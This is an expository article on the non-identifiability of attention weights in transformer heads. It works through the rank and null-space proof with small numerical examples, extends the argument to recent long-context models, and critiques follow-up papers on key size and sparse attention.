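# Non-identifiability of attention weights in transformers, and effective attention

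## How an attention head computes its output, and what "identifiable" means

The transformer is a neural-network design for processing sequences, especially text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes it as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For every pair of words, a head computes an attention weight, a number that sets how much the second word contributes to the new representation of the first. Researchers can plot these weights as a heatmap, and many have taken the heatmap as an account of what the model relied on. Whether this is justified depends in part on whether a head's output determines the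 weights that produced it. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that for long inputs it does not.

### From tokens to attention weights

A preprocessing step splits a transformer's input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. BERT, the Google language model on which Brunner and colleagues ran their experiments, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) put a special classification token at the start of every input and used separator tokens to mark where one text ends and the next begins. Each token's starting vector is the sum of three vectors, one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for which of two sentences it belongs to. Without the position vector, BERT's heads would have no access to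 word order. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two main versions, these vectors have 768 entries.

Let n be the number of tokens and E the matrix whose n rows are the vectors that enter a layer. In the first layer, those rows are the starting vectors. In later layers, each row is a mixture of many tokens. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much of each row comes from the input token at the same position. The median share was 30.6% after BERT's first layer and 10.7% after its last. So "the weight on *make*" in layer 8 means the weight on the vector at the position of *make* in that layer.

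A head multiplies each row of E by three learned matrices to turn each token into three shorter vectors: a query and a key with d_k entries each, and a value with d_v entries. The head then does something like a lookup, comparing one token's query with every token's key and adding up the values, with more weight on those whose keys match the query better.

Suppose the head is updating token i, which we can call the reading token. It first takes the dot product of token i's query with token j's key, for every j: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Next it divides each of these scores by the square root of d_k. Vaswani and colleagues added this division because they suspected that long vectors produce large dot products, which slow down learning. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d_k, and the division brings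 the variance back to 1. Finally the head applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

The result A_ij is the attention weight that reading token i gives to token j. The weights form the n-by-n matrix A, and a is a single row of A, containing the weights of one reading token. Every weight is positive because exponentials are positive, and the division makes each row sum to one. The probability constraint is the requirement that a row be non-negative and sum to one.

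For example, if a reading token's scaled scores for three tokens are 0, 0.69 and 0, their exponentials are 1, about 2 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 4, gives the row of weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25).

In models that write text from left to right, the head also sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. At the tenth token, the head therefore averages over at most ten tokens.

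### From weights to output

The weights have one job, which is to average the value vectors. The head's result for reading token i is

$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij} v_j$$

or AV for all the reading tokens at once, where V is the matrix of value vectors. Let the three tokens above have one-dimensional values 0, 1 and 2. With weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) the average is 0.25·0 + 0.5·1 + 0.25·2 = 1. This three-token example, with n = 3 and d_v = 1, is small enough to check by hand, and it already has the property that causes the trouble.

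One more matrix comes in because a layer has several heads. Vaswani and colleagues lay the results of all h heads end to end and multiply the long vector by a learned matrix, the output projection. Matrix multiplication works block by block, so we can cut that matrix into h slabs with d_v rows each, one slab H per head, and get the same answer by adding:

$$[A_1V_1, \dots, A_hV_h]\,W^O = A_1V_1H_1 + \dots + A_hV_hH_h$$

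Joining the heads and then projecting gives the same result as projecting each head and then summing, so we can study each head's contribution separately. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) draw the two computations side by side in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*. For one head, let T = VH. Each row of T is one token's value vector after the output projection, and the head's output is the product AT. The layer sums the outputs of its heads, adds each token's input vector, and passes the result to the rest of the network.

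For a given input, the rest of the network depends on A only through the product AT. Replacing A with a different matrix that gives the same AT would leave every later computation, including the model's prediction, unchanged. So it is natural to hold the head's output fixed when asking how much the weights could have varied.

BERT-base splits its 768 dimensions evenly among the 12 heads of each layer, so d_k = d_v = 64. Its 12 layers have 144 heads in all. The original translation model split 512 dimensions among 8 heads, which also gives 64 per head.

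| Symbol | Meaning | BERT-base, 128 tokens | Three-token example |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | number of tokens | 128 | 3 |
| d_k | length of a query or key vector | 64 | any |
| d_v | length of a value vector (head dimension) | 64 | 1 |
| A | attention weights, one row per reading token | 128 × 128 | 3 × 3 |
| T | projected value vectors, one row per token | 128 × 768 | 3 × 1 |

### Why anyone asked

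Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, called attention "naturally interpretable" because each weight has a simple arithmetical meaning. In one BERT head, a direct object put its largest weight on its verb 86.8% of the time, while always guessing the word at the best fixed distance was right 40.0% of the time. Others went further and treated the tokens with the largest weights as the reason for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) disputed this in *Attention is not Explanation*. For one negative movie review, their model put its weight on *waste*, but they constructed different weights that favoured *was* and got the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that weights swapped in by hand are not a real alternative, because a trained part of the model computes the weights, and that an explanation can be useful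 without being the only one. Both papers studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how researchers then moved from looking at heatmaps to removing heads and measuring how much the model's performance dropped.

### Identifiability

The term "identifiable", which Brunner and colleagues brought to this dispute, is older than neural language models. In *On Structural Identifiability*, Bellman and Åström (1970) asked how far measurements of a system's inputs and outputs can reveal its internal structure, and which experiments would uniquely determine its internal couplings. They focused particularly on compartmental models, such as those describing a drug passing between blood and tissue at unknown rates. Jacquez and Greif, who credit them with the term, warn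 that statisticians, econometricians and control engineers do not always use this vocabulary in the same sense.

*Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting* gives the current definition, under which a parameter is structurally identifiable if any two parameter settings that produce the same output for all valid inputs must give it the same value. When a parameter is not identifiable, a change in another parameter can completely cancel the effect of changing it. For example, in one model of blood-sugar regulation, two parameters affect the output only through their product, so even perfect measurements would determine the product but not either factor. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish this from practical non-identifiability, where the model's form would allow the parameter to be determined but the data are too few or too noisy.

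Brunner and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a small regression, y = x₁b₁ + x₂b₂, where y, x₁ and x₂ are known and we want to find b₁ and b₂. Suppose we have one observation, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and y = 4. The coefficients (4, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2) all fit it exactly, as does every other point on the line b₁ + 2b₂ = 4. A better fitting method would not narrow these down, because they all fit equally well. If we add a second observation, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and y = 3, only (2, 1) fits both.

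An attention head's output gives the same kind of equation, with the attention weights as the coefficients and the rows of T in place of the x's. In the three-token example, the output is 0·a₁ + 1·a₂ + 2·a₃, which gives one equation for three unknown weights. The requirement that the weights sum to one adds only one more equation. Brunner and colleagues call a head's attention weights for a given input identifiable if the head's output uniquely determines them.

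Attention differs from the regression in a way that makes identification harder. The coefficients b stay fixed as observations accumulate, but a head computes new attention weights for each input from that input's queries and keys. A new sentence therefore brings a new output and a new set of unknown weights, so it can't serve as a second observation of the same row. The learned matrices that produce the queries, keys and values do stay fixed across inputs. Whether the model's behaviour on all inputs determines those matrices is a separate question, closer to the one Bellman and Åström posed.

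Anyone who runs the model can print A to as many digits as they like, even when its weights are unidentifiable. The weights are unidentifiable if other weights would have led to the same head output. In that case, the printed pattern contains details that don't affect anything downstream.

Researchers disagree somewhat over which "other weights" should count. Brunner and colleagues consider only the averaging step, so they call A unidentifiable if a different A gives the same AT. Bhardwaj and colleagues also require that the head's queries and keys could have produced the alternative, which makes their test for unidentifiability stricter.

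### Rank and null space

Two rows of weights, a and a′, give the same output exactly when (a − a′)T = 0. The changes to a row of weights that leave the output the same make up the null space of T (strictly, the *left* null space, since the row multiplies T from the left). The null space always contains the zero vector, and if it contains nothing else, the output determines the weights.

The size of the null space depends on the rank of T, which is the largest number of rows one can pick such that none is a linear combination of the others. If one token's row is a linear combination of other tokens' rows, the head could shift weight from that token to the others in the right proportions without changing its output. Each row beyond the rank adds one independent way to do this, so the null space has n − rank(T) independent directions.

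In the three-token example, T has the rows 0, 1 and 2. The first row is zero and the third is twice the second, so T has rank 1 and there are 3 − 1 = 2 independent harmless changes. One is (1, 0, 0), because adding any amount of weight to a token with value 0 doesn't affect the weighted sum. Another is (0, −2, 1), which takes two units of weight off the token with value 1 and gives one unit to the token with value 2. The probability constraint rules out each change by itself, since the first raises the total weight by one and the second lowers it by one, but their sum, (1, −2, 1), keeps the total the same.

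Subtracting 0.2 times that change from the earlier weights, (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), gives (0.05, 0.9, 0.05). These are still valid attention weights, and the output is 0.9·1 + 0.05·2 = 1, the same as before. Adding 0.1 times the change instead gives (0.35, 0.3, 0.35), and the output is again 1. On a heatmap, the middle token would look by far the most important in the first case and the least important in the second.

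Three tokens with one-dimensional values are an extreme case. A real head typically has 64-dimensional values, but real inputs often have far more than 64 tokens. Brunner and colleagues proved that attention weights are not identifiable when the number of tokens, n, exceeds the value dimension, d_v. Their remedy, effective attention, subtracts from each row of weights the part that lies in the null space.

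## The proof that many attention patterns give the same output

Brunner and colleagues prove the theorem by counting the independent changes to a row of weights that leave the head's output unchanged. They then discard the changes that would alter the row's sum and scale down the rest so that no weight becomes negative.

### The rank bound

Each row of weights has n − rank(T) independent harmless changes, so everything depends on how large the rank of T can get. T is the product of three matrices:

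$$T = E\,W^V H$$

E holds the token vectors that enter the layer, each with d entries, W^V is the learned matrix that produces the value vectors, and H is the head's slab of the output projection. A product of matrices never has a higher rank than any of its factors, and no matrix has a higher rank than its number of rows or of columns. Since d_v is smaller than d, this gives

$$\mathrm{rank}(T) \le \min(n, d, d_v) = \min(n, d_v)$$

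The cause is a bottleneck. Whatever a token contributes through this head has to pass through d_v numbers. Multiplying by H writes those numbers out as a longer vector, but every row of T is still a combination of the same d_v rows of H. With d_v = 64, at most 64 rows of T can be independent, however long the input. Subtracting from n gives the size of the null space:

$$n - \mathrm{rank}(T) \ge n - d_v$$

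For BERT-base with a 128-token input, each row of A can therefore be changed in at least 64 independent ways without changing the output. The bound is exact when E, W^V and H have full rank and multiplying them doesn't reduce the rank further. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) gives the same bound for V, the value matrix before the output projection. Any change to A that leaves AV unchanged also leaves AT unchanged, and the converse holds whenever H has rank d_v.

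A harmless change in one head leaves every later computation unchanged, so we can make such changes in many heads and layers at once without changing the prediction. For the same reason, we can't learn more about a head's attention weights from the final prediction than from the head's own output.

### Keeping the sum at one

Most of these changes would break the probability constraint. For the new row to sum to one, the entries of the change, written ã, have to sum to zero. Brunner and colleagues fold this requirement into the matrix by adding a column of ones to T. A change is now acceptable if

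$$\tilde a\,[T, \mathbf{1}] = 0$$

The extra column raises the rank by at most one, so at least n − d_v − 1 independent changes remain. The proof therefore guarantees alternative attention weights when n is greater than d_v + 1. This requires one more token than the condition in the paper's abstract, "sequences longer than the attention head dimension".

The extra token matters in the smallest cases. With two tokens whose one-dimensional values are 0 and 1, n exceeds d_v, and T has a null space because weight on the token with value 0 doesn't affect the output. But the output equals a₂, and a₁ must be 1 − a₂, so the weights are identifiable.

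Naim and Asher (2024) state the condition as n > d_v + 1 in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*. They present this as filling a gap, because they say Brunner and colleagues had not shown that several of the alternatives satisfy the softmax constraints. Brunner and colleagues' null-space count does not show this on its own, but they go on to prove it, with the same threshold.

The sum requirement does not always reduce the number of independent changes. If three tokens all have the value 5, the output is 5 times the sum of the weights, so any change that preserves the output also preserves the sum. The exact number of independent changes is n − rank([T, **1**]), which is at least n − d_v − 1.

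### Keeping every weight non-negative

It remains to check that the new weights aren't negative. The softmax makes every weight strictly positive, so each one has some room to fall. If ã is a harmless change, so is any multiple of it, and a small enough multiple can't push any weight below zero. To find out how small, look at each token whose weight the change reduces and ask how far we can go before that weight hits zero. The token that gets there first sets the limit:

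$$\lambda_{\max} = \min_{i:\ \tilde a_i < 0} \frac{a_i}{-\tilde a_i}$$

Every row a + λã with λ between 0 and λ_max is a valid set of attention weights that gives the same output as a. Since λ_max is greater than zero, there are infinitely many such rows, which completes the proof. The proof counts any valid row as an alternative, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues also require that the head's queries and keys could produce it.

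### The three-token example worked through

With token values 0, 1 and 2, the matrix [T, **1**] has the rows (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1). Its rank is 2, which leaves one independent change, (1, −2, 1). Suppose the head computes the weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The output is 0.5·1 + 0.3·2 = 1.1, and every row of the form

$$(0.2 + t,\ 0.5 - 2t,\ 0.3 + t)$$

gives 1.1 as well. If t is positive, only token 2 loses weight, and it runs out at t = 0.5/2 = 0.25. If t is negative, tokens 1 and 3 both lose weight, and token 1 runs out first, at t = −0.2.

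| t | Token 1 (value 0) | Token 2 (value 1) | Token 3 (value 2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | 1.1 |

The weights run from nearly everything on token 2 to nothing on it. (A softmax can't produce the exact zeros in the first and last rows, but it can come as close to them as we like.)

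The output still limits the possible weights. Token 3 must have a weight of at least 0.1, because the other two tokens have values of 0 and 1 and can't average to more than 1 without it. An unidentifiable weight may therefore still be bounded, and how tightly depends on the output and the values of the other tokens.

### When one token has nearly all the weight

The theorem gives the number of directions in which the weights can move without changing the output, but not how far they can move. Suppose the head in the three-token example computes the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), so that the output is 0.03. Adding t(1, −2, 1) still leaves the output unchanged, but t can only run from −0.01 to 0.005, which takes the row from (0.97, 0.03, 0) to (0.985, 0, 0.015). The weights are unidentifiable in the strict sense, but readers would interpret all of these heatmaps the same way.

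Brunner and colleagues note the case of a "one-hot" row, which puts all its weight on one token. Only that token can lose weight, because the others already have zero. If the null space contains no change that takes weight from that token alone, the original row is the only solution.

How far a one-hot row can move depends on which token has the weight. If it is token 2, the row is (0, 1, 0), and the change (1, −2, 1) takes weight only from token 2. The row can move as far as (0.5, 0, 0.5), because the value 1 is the average of 0 and 2. If all the weight is on token 1, there is no alternative, because no mixture of 1 and 2 gives 0. For value vectors of any length, a one-hot row has an alternative exactly when the chosen token's value vector is a weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. In 64 dimensions, a vector can easily lie farther in some direction than all the others, even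 among hundreds of tokens, so that it is not a weighted average of them. So a head that puts 99% of its weight on one token of a long text may have hundreds of independent changes that preserve its output, but almost no room to move along any of them.

For this reason, the size of the null space is a poor measure of how misleading a particular heatmap is. The theorem casts far more doubt on interpretations of spread-out rows than on one like "this head looks almost only at the previous word".

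### Short inputs can fail too

For inputs of up to d_v tokens, the rank bound allows T to have full rank, in which case the weights are identifiable. Full rank is not guaranteed, because the value vectors of a short input may be linearly dependent.

Bhardwaj and colleagues checked this on a single-layer transformer they trained to classify IMDB film reviews by sentiment. They estimated the rank of T for the layer's first head by counting its singular values above a small threshold, since a matrix's rank is the number of its non-zero singular values. The measured rank equalled the number of tokens for reviews of up to 64 tokens and stayed at 64 for longer ones, so this head's weights were identifiable on the short reviews.

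The test covers one head of a small model, and it is easy to pass. A singular value counts towards the rank if it exceeds the largest singular value times the machine precision times either the number of tokens or the length of a token vector, whichever is larger. With vectors of 512 entries and inputs of at most 512 tokens, this threshold is about 0.00006 of the largest singular value. A direction in which the output responds ten thousand times more weakly than in the strongest one would still count. An input can therefore pass the test even when some changes to the attention weights barely affect the output.

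Repeated words can make attention weights non-identifiable even in a short input. Many recent models encode position by rotating the queries and keys (rotary position embeddings) but not the values, so two occurrences of the same token have identical value vectors in the first layer. In the seven-word sentence "she fed the cat and the dog", a first-layer head computing its output at *dog* can shift any amount of weight from one *the* to the other without changing that output. BERT avoids this particular failure because it adds a different position vector to each token before the first layer.

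### Models that write from left to right

Brunner and colleagues worked with BERT, where every token can attend to every other, and remarked that the analysis extends easily to models such as GPT. It does, but it needs a small adjustment, because the shrinking step requires every weight to be positive and the causal mask in a left-to-right model sets the weights on later tokens to exactly zero. We therefore count only the unmasked tokens. The token at position i can attend to i tokens, so its row has at least i − d_v − 1 independent harmless changes.

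In the three-token example, the first token can only attend to itself. The second sees the values 0 and 1, and its output determines its weights. Only the third token's weights can change without changing its output. In a model with 64-dimensional values, the proof guarantees one independent change of this kind at position 66 and one more at each later position. A heatmap of a long text therefore mixes rows near the top that the output may determine completely with rows near the bottom that it hardly constrains. The last row has the most freedom, and an analyst would naturally inspect it to explain the model's next word.

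### From one head to a whole layer

So far we have considered the output of a single head. Later layers receive only the sum of the heads' outputs, so changes in different heads might cancel. Whether they can depends on the output projection W^O, which maps the h·d_v numbers from all h heads to d numbers for each reading token.

In BERT-base, h·d_v equals d, so W^O is square. If W^O is also invertible, we can recover each head's output from the layer's output, so a change in one head's output cannot cancel a change in another's. Applying the single-head theorem to each head then tells us which attention patterns give the same layer output.

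In some newer models, the heads produce more numbers per token than the model's width, so the output projection cannot preserve all the information in them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 64 heads of dimension 64 and a width of 2,880 for both open-weight models. The heads produce 4,096 numbers per token, so the projection maps at least 1,216 independent directions of head output to zero. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2026, has 24 heads of dimension 256 and a width of 5,120. Its heads produce 6,144 numbers per token, so the projection maps at least 1,024 independent directions to zero.

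Fixing only the layer's output, rather than each head's separate output, lowers the number of tokens at which the weights become free to vary. For one reading token that can see n tokens, the h heads have h·n weights in total. The layer's output supplies at most d equations, and the requirement that each head's weights sum to one supplies h more. In Qwen3.8-27B, the weights outnumber the equations once the token can see 215 tokens, whereas the theorem for a single head requires 258. From 215 to 257 tokens, the heads' separate outputs might determine all the weights, but the layer's output can't.

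### The null space in current models

A 512-token input was long when Brunner and colleagues wrote their paper. Context lengths have since grown by a factor of hundreds, while value vectors have grown little.

The gpt-oss models alternate between layers where a token can attend to the full context of up to 131,072 tokens and layers where it can attend only to a window of 128 tokens. OpenAI also added a learned constant to the denominator of each head's softmax, so the weights on the tokens can sum to less than one. Since the sum is no longer fixed, it no longer removes a direction, and the count for these models is n − d_v instead of n − d_v − 1. Groups of eight heads share one set of value vectors, so the heads in a group have essentially the same null space, but this doesn't change its size.

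In Qwen3.8-27B, 16 of the 64 layers use softmax attention, with a native context length of 262,144 tokens. The theorem does not apply to the other 48, which use a form of linear attention that keeps a running summary of the text and has no softmax rows.

A head may average over only part of a long context. According to its model card, *Hy4 Preview*, an open-weight model with 770 billion parameters, has a context length of one million tokens, but an indexer selects 2,048 of them for attention. The model also compresses keys and values to 512 dimensions, so a head's value matrix has a rank of at most 512, whatever the head's size.

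| Model and layer | Rank of T, at most | Tokens the last position attends to | Independent harmless changes to its row, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 64 | 512 | 447 |
| gpt-oss, full-context layers | 64 | 131,072 | 131,008 |
| gpt-oss, windowed layers | 64 | 128 | 64 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, softmax layers | 256 | 262,144 | 261,887 |
| Hy4 Preview | 512 | 2,048 | 1,535 |

When Qwen3.8-27B runs at its full context length, more than 99.9% of the independent ways to change a row of attention weights in its softmax layers have no effect on the head's output. The size of this null space depends on how many tokens the head averages over, not on the model's advertised context length, so the windowed layers of gpt-oss have a smaller null space at 131,072 tokens than BERT-base has at 512.

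### A 2026 restatement, and what its authors conclude from it

*Inference Time Context Sparsity* (Joshi, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the same theorem and uses it to argue about how to build language models. Suppose a head averages N value vectors of length d. If d < N − 1, two different attention distributions exist that give the same output. This condition is the same as n > d_v + 1.

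Their proof starts from the uniform distribution, which gives every token the weight 1/N. They show that some non-zero change z leaves both the output and the sum alone, and scale it so that its largest entry has size 1. Then they add and subtract a fraction of it:

$$a = \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1} + \frac{\beta}{N} z, \qquad a' = \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1} - \frac{\beta}{N} z, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

Every weight in both rows lies between (1 − β)/N and (1 + β)/N, so all are positive. For example, if the values are 0, 1 and 2, z is (0.5, −1, 0.5). With β = 0.9, the two rows are about (0.48, 0.03, 0.48) and (0.18, 0.63, 0.18), and both give the output 1. Starting from the uniform distribution makes the proof short but the result weaker. Joshi and colleagues show that at least one pair of rows gives the same output, while Brunner and colleagues, whom they don't cite, show that every row a softmax can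 produce has alternatives with the same output.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the vectors need about a million entries to keep all attention patterns over a million tokens distinguishable after the averaging. They call dense attention, in which a head gives weight to every token, "inherently lossy" for long contexts, and argue that heads should attend to a small selection of tokens instead.

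The theorem gives little support to this recommendation. A head outputs a weighted average, and later layers don't need to recover the weights. Joshi and colleagues compare their result with a proof that recurrent models need a memory that grows with the length of the text to look up an arbitrary token. But a softmax head can look up any token even when its value vectors have few dimensions, by putting nearly all its weight on that token.

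Selecting tokens doesn't necessarily make the weights identifiable either. Two patterns with at most k non-zero weights each differ in at most 2k places. If any 2k rows of [T, **1**] are linearly independent, two different patterns of this kind can't give the same output. This requires 2k to be at most d_v + 1, so k can be at most 32 for 64-dimensional values and 128 for 256-dimensional values. Keeping one token in 50 of a 32,000-token context leaves 640, which is above both limits.

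The experiments in the same paper are better evidence for sparse attention. Joshi and colleagues tested 20 models, mostly by keeping only the tokens with the largest weights while the model generated text. On 58 software-repair tasks where every configuration produced a patch that could be scored, Qwen3.5-27B solved 77.6% with dense attention, 79.3% when it kept about a fifth of the tokens, and 75.9% when it kept about 4%. Over all the tasks that the test harness graded, the rates were 61.4%, 53.1% and 51.8%. Joshi and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to crashes in the software serving the sparse versions. Scores can drop much more for small models. On a hard retrieval benchmark, Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 60 points to 38 at the 50-fold setting.

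Non-identifiability doesn't explain why the larger models perform so well. The theorem covers changes to the attention weights that leave the output the same, but in the 4% configuration on the repair tasks, dropping the other tokens changed the attention outputs by about 8.8% from the dense ones. Qwen3.5-27B still solved most of the same tasks with these somewhat different vectors.

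## Whether queries and keys could produce the alternative patterns

The non-identifiability proof changes a row of weights directly, but a transformer can change it only through the queries and keys. Bhardwaj and colleagues (ACL 2021) object that the proof doesn't account for this, so they count an alternative pattern only if some queries and keys could have produced it.

### The rank limit on the scores

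Let Q and K be the matrices whose rows are the tokens' queries and keys. The scores that go into the softmax form the n-by-n matrix

$$S = \frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Q and K have d_k columns each, so S has rank at most d_k. For a 128-token input to BERT-base, where d_k = 64, at most 64 of the 128 rows of S can be linearly independent.

To find out whether a head could produce some pattern A′, we work back from weights to scores. Adding a constant to every score in a row multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which the softmax divides out. Sui, Zhang and Tang (2026), in *Intrinsic Interaction Geometry Controls the Low-Rank Complexity of Softmax Attention*, point out that the weights otherwise determine the scores completely. The scores behind A′ must therefore be log A′_ij + c_i for some constants c_i, and the pattern passes the test if some choice of constants gives a matrix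 of rank d_k or less. Subtracting the first column of log A′ from every column always gives the lowest possible rank.

*Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) proves that a score matrix of rank 2 can have a softmax of full rank. The rank limit therefore applies to the scores and not to the weights, so measuring the rank of A′ would not show whether queries and keys could produce it.

The limit has no effect on short inputs. Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, proved that for any pattern of positive weights, some query and key matrices produce it. The proof requires that the head size d_k is at least the input length n and that the token vectors are linearly independent. Smaller heads cannot produce some patterns. Bhojanapalli and colleagues consider this a defect and recommend making d_k as large as n. Bhardwaj and colleagues see the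 limit as useful, because a head that can produce fewer patterns has fewer alternatives to the one it computed.

### What Bhardwaj and colleagues prove, and what they postulate

Their proposition is about a head without a softmax, which would average the value vectors using the raw scores. The scores of such a head are not identifiable, even with the rank limit. For example, if d_k = 1, every row of scores is a multiple λs of one row s. Let z be a harmless change, one with zT = 0. Adding λz to each row λs makes every row a multiple of s + z, so the rank is still 1, and no output changes. For larger d_k, harmless changes can be chosen freely for d_k independent rows, and each remaining row gets the matching combination of them.

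The softmax breaks this construction, because applying it to a linear combination of score rows does not give the same combination of weight rows. For real attention weights, Bhardwaj and colleagues show the weaker result that an arbitrary alternative satisfying the probability constraint may need a score matrix of rank n − 1, so a head can't produce every alternative once n exceeds d_k + 1. From this they postulate that the attention matrix "becomes more identifiable as the size of key vector decreases". Their conclusion describes this as proved, but the argument shows only that a head can't produce some alternatives, and the weights are identifiable only if it can't produce any of them.

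### The sampling test

They supplemented the argument with an experiment on a one-layer IMDB classifier, using reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, which are long enough for the theorem to apply. For each review they built 1,000 alternative patterns. They added a random combination of the harmless changes to each row, with coefficients drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, then shrank the row's change until no weight was negative, as in Brunner and colleagues' proof. They then took the logarithms of each pattern's weights, subtracted the first column, and measured the rank of the resulting matrix.

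Every alternative needed a score matrix of full rank, but the head can only produce matrices of rank at most 64. After subtracting the first column, full rank is at most n − 1, which is 65 even for the shortest reviews. Bhardwaj and colleagues correctly conclude that these alternatives do not show the weights to be unidentifiable, but the test does not show whether other alternatives do.

The three-token example makes the problem visible. Let all three tokens act as reading tokens, and let d_k = 1, so each query and each key is a single number. Suppose the keys are 1, 0 and 2 and the queries are 0.69, −0.69 and 0. Now replace the keys with 1, 0 and −1 and the queries with −0.44, 0.22 and 0:

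| Reading token | Weights, keys (1, 0, 2) | Weights, keys (1, 0, −1) | Output in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.29, 0.14, 0.57) | (0.20, 0.31, 0.49) | 1.29 |
| 2 | (0.29, 0.57, 0.14) | (0.41, 0.33, 0.26) | 0.86 |
| 3 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.00 |

Both patterns come from score matrices of rank 1 and produce the same outputs. Token 2 attends mainly to itself in one pattern and mainly to token 1 in the other.

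Random sampling would almost never find the second pattern. Each row can move by a multiple of (1, −2, 1), so the alternatives fill a three-dimensional region, with one coordinate per row. For the scores to have rank 1, the ratio of log(a₁/a₂) to log(a₃/a₂) must be the same in every row where the two logs aren't both zero. It is 1 to 2 in the original pattern and 1 to −1 in the replacement. The patterns that meet this requirement form only a curve inside the region, and a randomly sampled point has probability zero of landing on it. Sampling would therefore make it look as if every alternative needs rank 2, even though the table contains one that needs rank 1.

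The same thing happens in higher dimensions. A matrix has rank at most 64 when the determinant of every 65-by-65 submatrix is zero. These determinants are real-analytic functions of the alternative's position in the region, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) gives a short proof that such a function is zero only on a set of zero volume, unless it is zero everywhere. So if one sampled alternative has rank above 64, some determinant isn't zero everywhere, and the alternatives with rank at most 64 have zero volume. We should then expect the other 999 draws to fail too, whether or not the head has producible alternatives.

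### Counting the alternatives a head could produce

We can get further by counting dimensions. The count below is a calculation and not a published result.

The queries and keys of n tokens contain 2·n·d_k numbers, but some changes to them have no effect on the weights. Multiplying the queries by an invertible d_k-by-d_k matrix has no effect if we multiply the keys by its inverse transpose, which removes d_k² dimensions. Adding the same vector to every key shifts each row of scores by a constant, which removes another d_k. The patterns a head can produce therefore have

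$$2nd_k - d_k^2 - d_k = d_k(2n - 1 - d_k)$$

free dimensions. Keeping the output the same for all n reading tokens imposes n·d_v equations, since each output has d_v independent entries. The surplus is

$$d_k(2n - 1 - d_k) - n\,d_v$$

According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), standard implementations set d_k equal to d_v. The surplus is then d_v(n − 1 − d_v), which is positive exactly when n is greater than d_v + 1, the same condition as in the original theorem. For 128 tokens and 64-dimensional heads, the surplus is 64 · 63 = 4,032. Without the rank limit, the alternatives would have 128 · 63 = 8,064 dimensions, so the limit removes half of them. At 512 tokens, the rank limit removes seven-eighths of the dimensions and leaves 28,608. In the three-token example, the surplus is 1, so the alternatives form a curve.

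These figures also show why random draws in the sampling test miss the producible alternatives. Even for a 66-token review, the producible alternatives have only 64 dimensions in a 66-dimensional space, so they have zero volume.

When d_k equals d_v, small changes to the keys can produce alternative patterns. Any small change other than a shift or linear transformation common to all keys disturbs every reading token's output, which has d_v entries. Each reading token's query has d_k adjustable entries, just enough to restore that output. This adjustment works if the d_v-by-d_k matrix of covariances between the tokens' values and keys, weighted by that reading token's attention weights, is invertible. The new keys and queries then give a different pattern with the same output.

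When d_k is smaller than d_v, adjusting the queries alone can't restore the outputs, so some of the freedom in the keys must be used to restore them too. The table gives the result for 64-dimensional values.

| d_k | Fewest tokens with a positive surplus | Surplus at 128 tokens | Surplus at 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 66 | 4,032 | 28,608 |
| 48 | 74 | 1,744 | 14,032 |
| 40 | 103 | 408 | 6,552 |
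| 36 | 167 | −308 | 2,764 |
| 33 | 562 | −866 | −98 |
| 32 | none | −1,056 | −1,056 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues are right that a smaller d_k leaves fewer alternatives. But for long inputs the surplus disappears only when d_k is about half of d_v or less. A modest reduction only somewhat increases the input length at which alternatives begin. Where the surplus is negative, the count rules out continuous families of alternatives, but isolated ones could still exist.

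### What the count assumes

The count assumes generic position, meaning that the covariance matrices above are invertible and the equations neither depend on each other nor conflict. Exceptions are rare in the same sense that points on the curve are rare in the region, but training does not choose parameters at random, so a trained model could still be one. The covariances also shrink towards zero when a reading token puts almost all its weight on one token. The attention weights in such a row can change only slightly under the original theorem too.

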